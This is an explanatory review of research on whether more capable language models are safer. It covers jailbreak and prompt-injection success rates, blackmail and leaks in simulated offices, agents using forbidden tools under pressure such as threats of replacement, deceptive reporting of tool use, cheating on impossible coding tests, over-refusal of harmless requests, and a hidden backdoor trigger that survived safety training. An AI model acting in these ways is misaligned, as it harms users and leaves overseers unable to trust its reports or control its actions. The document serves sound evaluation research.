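The UK AI Security Institute says the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into building and testing them. Its experts tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a jailbreak that worked across many requests for help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute has found such jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

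This judgement is plausible and comes from people who have worked closely with the companies, but the institute does not publish a measure of effort to compare with the results. It also does not name the two systems or give their capability scores. The safeguards include separate monitoring programs, so the extra hours may reflect those programs more than the model itself. The institute notes that a more capable model can be easier to misuse if its monitor is too weak to understand everything the model can.

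The research organisation FAR.AI found a similar spread among leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each one's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Because the four models came from four different developers, the test can't show why some products are much better defended than others.

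Small comparisons can also make capability look decisive when other factors could explain the result. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November study of instructions planted in technical documents, attacks succeeded 83.8% to 89.7% of the time on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. But Claude Sonnet 5 is also the newest of these models, and its developer's models do well in most of these tests. The study therefore doesn't show whether capability, age or developer produced the difference.

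An experiment in INFUSE comes closer to separating the effect of training from that of model size. It compares two Llama models with Meta-SecAlign, versions of the same models given extra training to resist planted instructions. The extra training reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Without it, the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one in this test.

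That training also has limits. The 70-billion-parameter version was also in the Arena, where the open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to replayed attacks than those from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

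## Do more capable models misbehave less of their own accord?

Many failures happen without an attacker. A model may repeat a popular misconception, agree with a user who is wrong, cheat on a programming task or blackmail someone in a simulated office. Some of these failures become rarer as models become more capable and others don't, and the result often depends on how the test counts them.

### What the correlations looked like in 2024

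In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models on safety tests and on 12 capability benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to combine the capability results into one score. They scored each safety test so that higher meant safer, then calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
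| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions about people | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer its user prefers | −0.67 |
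| WMDP, biology part | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with capability than two capability benchmarks typically did with each other (0.68 on average). This is probably partly because the combined capability score contains less noise than a single benchmark. Discrim-Eval and the jailbreaks may be unrelated to capability, since a correlation across 26 independent models has to reach about 0.39 to pass the usual significance threshold.

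Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing tests of what a model knows about right and wrong, where scores rise with capability, from tests of its propensities, or what it tends to do. The bias benchmark BBQ shows a similar contrast within a single test. Its scores correlate with capability at +0.77 when a passage contains the information needed to answer a question, but at −0.37 when the passage is ambiguous and a model can only guess from a stereotype. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability, because intuition had proved a poor guide to the correlations.

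Later studies support the distinction better than they support the individual figures. In the MASK study of lying, for example, models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lied more. But the 2024 result for sycophancy has mostly reversed on factual questions, and the link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks has gone from weakly negative to weakly positive.

### An audit of agent-safety tests

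In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues asked whether agent-safety tests reveal anything about a model beyond its capability. Their main panel had up to 22 models from nine developers. To score capability, they tested every model on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions under the same conditions.

Besides AgentHarm and InjecAgent, they used R-Judge, in which a model labels each of 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. They compared the scores with the models' behaviour in 40 customer-service tasks, 100 fictional decisions about blackmail or leaks, and 50 forbidden requests under three jailbreak templates. The first row of the table gives plain rank correlations with capability, and the others give partial correlations adjusted for it.

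| | Success at customer service | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Among the adjusted correlations, only the 0.72 is clearly distinguishable from chance. Models that complete fewer harmful tasks as agents also tend to give less help when a user tries to jailbreak them. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this correlation is not evidence of broader safety. AgentHarm scores had no relation to how often models refused harmless requests that looked dangerous, so indiscriminate refusal probably doesn't explain the link.

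The result also depends on how two models that could not complete AgentHarm would have scored. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46, and resampling whole developers would give an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

R-Judge's official score has a more basic fault. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

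F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The apparent link with capability also depends on the formula. MMLU scores correlated at +0.76 with F1 but only +0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless.

Testing only a few models made some relations look stronger than they were. There appeared to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, but it vanished across 18. Groups of seven can easily produce such a pattern by chance. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 models have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

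The correlation between capability and blackmail also weakened as the panel grew, from −0.44 originally to −0.16 across all 40 models. Among 19 added models, it was +0.07. Groups drawn from the larger panel with the original mix of developers had a typical correlation of −0.17, so the mix of developers alone doesn't explain the change. The original result may have been due to chance, because its 95% interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09. Over the same expansion, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34.

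### Differences between developers in the audit

The overall correlations hide opposite trends within developers. A positive figure here means that a developer's more capable models behaved more safely.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (5 models) | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic (5 models) | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI (8 models) | +0.64 | +0.59 |
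| Google (4 models) | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Mistral (4 models) | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Meta (4 models) | −0.40 | −0.40 |

There are so few models per developer that no single row is strong evidence. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that capability amplifies whichever consideration already dominates a model's plan, and the pattern fits that suggestion. But the same pattern would appear if capability had no effect and Anthropic and OpenAI gave their stronger models more safety training.

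After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues estimated that the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. These figures cover the seven developers with at least three models each. On the full panel, capability alone accounted for about 3% (0.16²) of the first and 12% (0.34²) of the second. The developer's share includes any ability that MMLU and GPQA miss, such as skill at planning, so it isn't a measure of the developer's care.

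The researchers describe all these analyses as exploratory, because they planned each stage after seeing the previous results. The blackmail measure is also fairly rough, because its two halves, blackmail and leaking, had a correlation of only 0.54.

### Forbidden tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* offers an agent two tools for the same job, one approved and one that its instructions forbid as dangerous. The approved tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 messages pressing it to finish, for example by citing a deadline or a threat to replace it. On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without these messages and 46.9% with them. Individual models' rates with the messages ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

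When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these failures. This is perhaps the clearest example of how models can know a rule and still tend to break it.

LMArena ratings, a measure of general quality, had a correlation of about 0.10 with the results. The paper's text describes this as a link with safety, but its chart caption describes it as a link with misuse. Whichever is correct, a correlation that small can't be distinguished from zero with 12 models. The results differed far more by developer, with an average of 26% for the four OpenAI models and 75% for the three Google models. Every OpenAI model had a lower rate than every Google model.

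Much of that gap depended on the tool's name. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, OpenAI's average rose to 53% and Google's to 79%, which shrank the gap from 49 points to 26. OpenAI's training seems to have made its models less likely to use tools whose names sound dangerous, which helps only when dangerous tools have such names.

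### Why one safety score is not enough

If all good behaviour had a common source, a study could average many safety tests and relate the result to capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this using 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's standing on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor accounted for only 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%.

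They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01). The researchers consider it well established that there are at least two factors, but not that there are exactly three.

Strictness also has a drawback, since models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. These effects partly cancel out in an average of the two benchmarks, and the average's correlation with capability would depend on how many tests of each kind it included. The study has no capability score, so it cannot show which factor correlates with capability.

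*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently ranked models alike, but safety benchmarks for the same concept did not. One possible reason is that a concept such as honesty covers several different behaviours.

### Deception and other misconduct

Results on lying differ between prompts that give the model a reason to lie and prompts that don't. In the MASK study, Ren and colleagues always gave the model a reason to lie, and lying rose with training compute. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used ordinary prompts without such a reason, and deception generally declined with model size and later release. Exceptions included GPT-4.1, which scored higher for deceptive intention than GPT-4o.

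Among more recent models, the trend can differ by task even within one developer's range. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,532 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first version is neutral and the second adds pressure, a reward, weak checks or a conflict of goals. The table gives the share of runs with deception in the second version, with each developer's less capable model first.

| Model | Reporting on tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
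|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.5% | 27.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8% | 31.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 28.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.4% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 21.9% | 99.5% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger models misreported their tool use less than their weaker ones but deceived more in coding, where deception includes exploiting the tests. The stronger of DeepSeek's two models misreported its tool use slightly more and deceived less in coding.

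GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are close enough on the Epoch Capabilities Index to treat as equally capable. They deceived at nearly identical rates when reporting on tool use, but Opus 5 deceived twice as often in coding. On the neutral version of the long tasks, Opus 5 deceived in 58.3% of runs, compared with 1.5% for Sol. General capability can't explain a gap that large. A narrower ability may explain some of it, since a model that loses track of a correction during a long task might appear to be hiding the correction.

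Claude Fable 5, a language model, graded all the runs. It agreed with human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

Reasoning before answering may reduce deception without improving conduct overall. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became more honest the longer they reasoned about dilemmas in which honesty had negative consequences. But in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models deceived less than the standard versions and openly broke the rules more often, in around 80% of cases, so measuring only deception would have shown an improvement.

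Other tests of misconduct by agents show little sign of a general trend with capability. In the 35 scenarios of *AM-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved 62.1% of the time on average, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash 54.6%, and the much older DeepSeek-R1 33.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to zero. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had 12 models run competing businesses and email one another. It measured capability by how much money each model made running a business alone, which is closer to the task than an exam score. This ranking did not correlate with how often a model's emails were misaligned, and stronger models did not single out weaker ones.

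### Sycophancy

More capable models usually give in less when a user disagrees with them on a question that has a right answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.73 between models' accuracy and their sycophancy rates. A user's disagreement is a weaker reason to change an answer when the model is more likely to be right.

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports an even stronger correlation with size, −0.96, among small open models that scored pictures of fantasy characters. The p-value implies a sample of only about six models. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Size alone would therefore be a poor basis for an adjustment.

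These results seem to contradict the 2024 figure of −0.67, which meant that more capable models were more sycophantic. The older test measures how often a model repeats the answer its user would prefer. To do that, a model first has to work out which answer the user prefers, so greater capability may make it do this more often even as it makes the model give in on facts less often.

Larger models in the same family can fail more often in one way and less often in another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a study of Qwen vision models in which visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 95.3% in the 72-billion-parameter version, while the use of language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

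A low rate can also mean that a model had little room to get worse. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), false pressure led o3 to abandon correct answers in 18.0% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13.0%. But GPT-4.1 started with a 92.5% bias towards accepting claims as true, so pressure to agree could hardly move it further. Researchers should report how often each model agrees without pressure.

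### Cheating on tasks

Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more or less, and differences in test design could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose two coding agents are equally inclined to cheat, and each tries to cheat on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly. If the weak agent can solve 60% of ordinary tasks and the strong one 90%, the weak agent tries to cheat on 20% of them and the strong one on 5%, so the strong agent looks more honest. If the test instead uses only impossible tasks, which agents can pass only by cheating, both try to cheat on half. The strong agent can then look less honest because it passes up to 50% of the tasks, while the weak agent passes 25% if half of its attempts work.

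*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 54.0% of one set. *EvilGenie* (2025) uses mostly solvable problems, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the cheating rate fell as accuracy rose. Its researchers acknowledge that cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on 20 tasks, offers some support for that idea, since more of the models tended to attempt cheating on the harder tasks.

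*SpecBench* (2026) also found less reward hacking, or gaming the score, among models with higher MMLU scores. It measures reward hacking as the gap between a program's pass rates on tests the agent can see and on hidden tests. If two agents both pass 95% of the visible tests, but the weaker one passes 60% of the hidden tests and the stronger one 85%, their gaps are 35 and 10 points. The weaker agent may have gamed the visible tests, or it may have tried honestly and written a poor program. The trend could therefore reflect skill as well as honesty.

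Anthropic's models seem to have improved since early 2025. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

Yet developers rank differently on different tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models 20 impossible coding tasks under different conditions. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, and none of the 264 cases of cheating appears to have come from the two Claude models. In *DecepEval*, Claude Opus 5 was twice as deceptive in coding as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two studies define misconduct differently and may not have used the same versions, but anyone claiming that one developer's models cheat less should at least name the test.

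GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut in the 200 written dilemmas the same researchers gave it. Across all five models, stated willingness to take shortcuts correlated only weakly with actual cheating (0.30, which could easily be chance). Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing how models behave when they work.

### Hallucination

It is hard to measure whether more capable models are less inclined to invent an answer, because each model gets different questions wrong. Asking about things that don't exist avoids that problem. In *PhantomBench* (2026), hallucination rates among the six main models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. They can often recognise an invented concept that they would explain if asked what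 it meant.

Such tests may still overstate how well models handle real but obscure subjects. *HalluHard* (2026) found that in some fields, including the arts, models were more likely to decline questions about fabricated items than about little-known real ones. Frequent refusal also has a drawback, since in *PhantomBench* the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more on real ones. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions.

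Longer answers can hide an improvement in accuracy. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that counts a whole response as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support, and suggests that stronger models may do badly because they give fuller explanations. Suppose a weak model makes three claims per answer, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, while a strong model makes ten claims with a 1% chance each:

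weak model: 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%
strong model: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

The strong model is twice as reliable per claim, but a larger share of its answers contains an error. Reporting errors both per claim and per answer would show this difference.

### The pattern by type of failure

The evidence is strong enough for a rough classification, though not for precise slopes.

| Failure | As capability rises | Differences at similar capability |
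|---|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods on factual tests | Falls | Moderate |
| Agreeing with a user who has the facts wrong | Usually falls | Wide among small models |
| Inventing an answer to an unanswerable question | No reliable trend | Up to tenfold |
| Lying or misreporting when there is a reason to | Depends on the task | Large |
| Cheating on coding tasks | Often rises on impossible tasks, falls on solvable ones | Large, but the order of developers varies |
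| Blackmail, leaks and use of forbidden tools | No reliable trend | Large, and greater between developers than between levels of capability |
| Having knowledge that could help build weapons | Rises | Depends partly on what developers remove |

Adjusting for capability matters most where capability and misbehavior are strongly correlated. For sycophancy on factual questions, where the correlation is −0.73, a linear adjustment would remove about 32% of the standard deviation between models. For blackmail and leaks on the larger panel, where the correlation is −0.16, it would remove about 1% and barely change the ranking.

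A failure that becomes more common with capability is not necessarily hard to train away. Canale asks how much corrective training a model needs to bring a failure below a fixed level, and models this effort as

effort = a × N^α

where N is the model's size and α determines how fast the effort grows. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 11% less training to correct false answers (10^−0.05 = 0.89) and three times as much to correct risky preferences (10^0.48 = 3.0). If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to model size, both problems become relatively cheaper to fix.

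The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, which means a model ten times larger would need nearly eight times the effort, but it was too uncertain to show whether the work would grow faster than such a budget. Training also has to target the right behaviour. Canale planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in the models. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour when the trainer knew the trigger, but the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when the trainer didn't know it.
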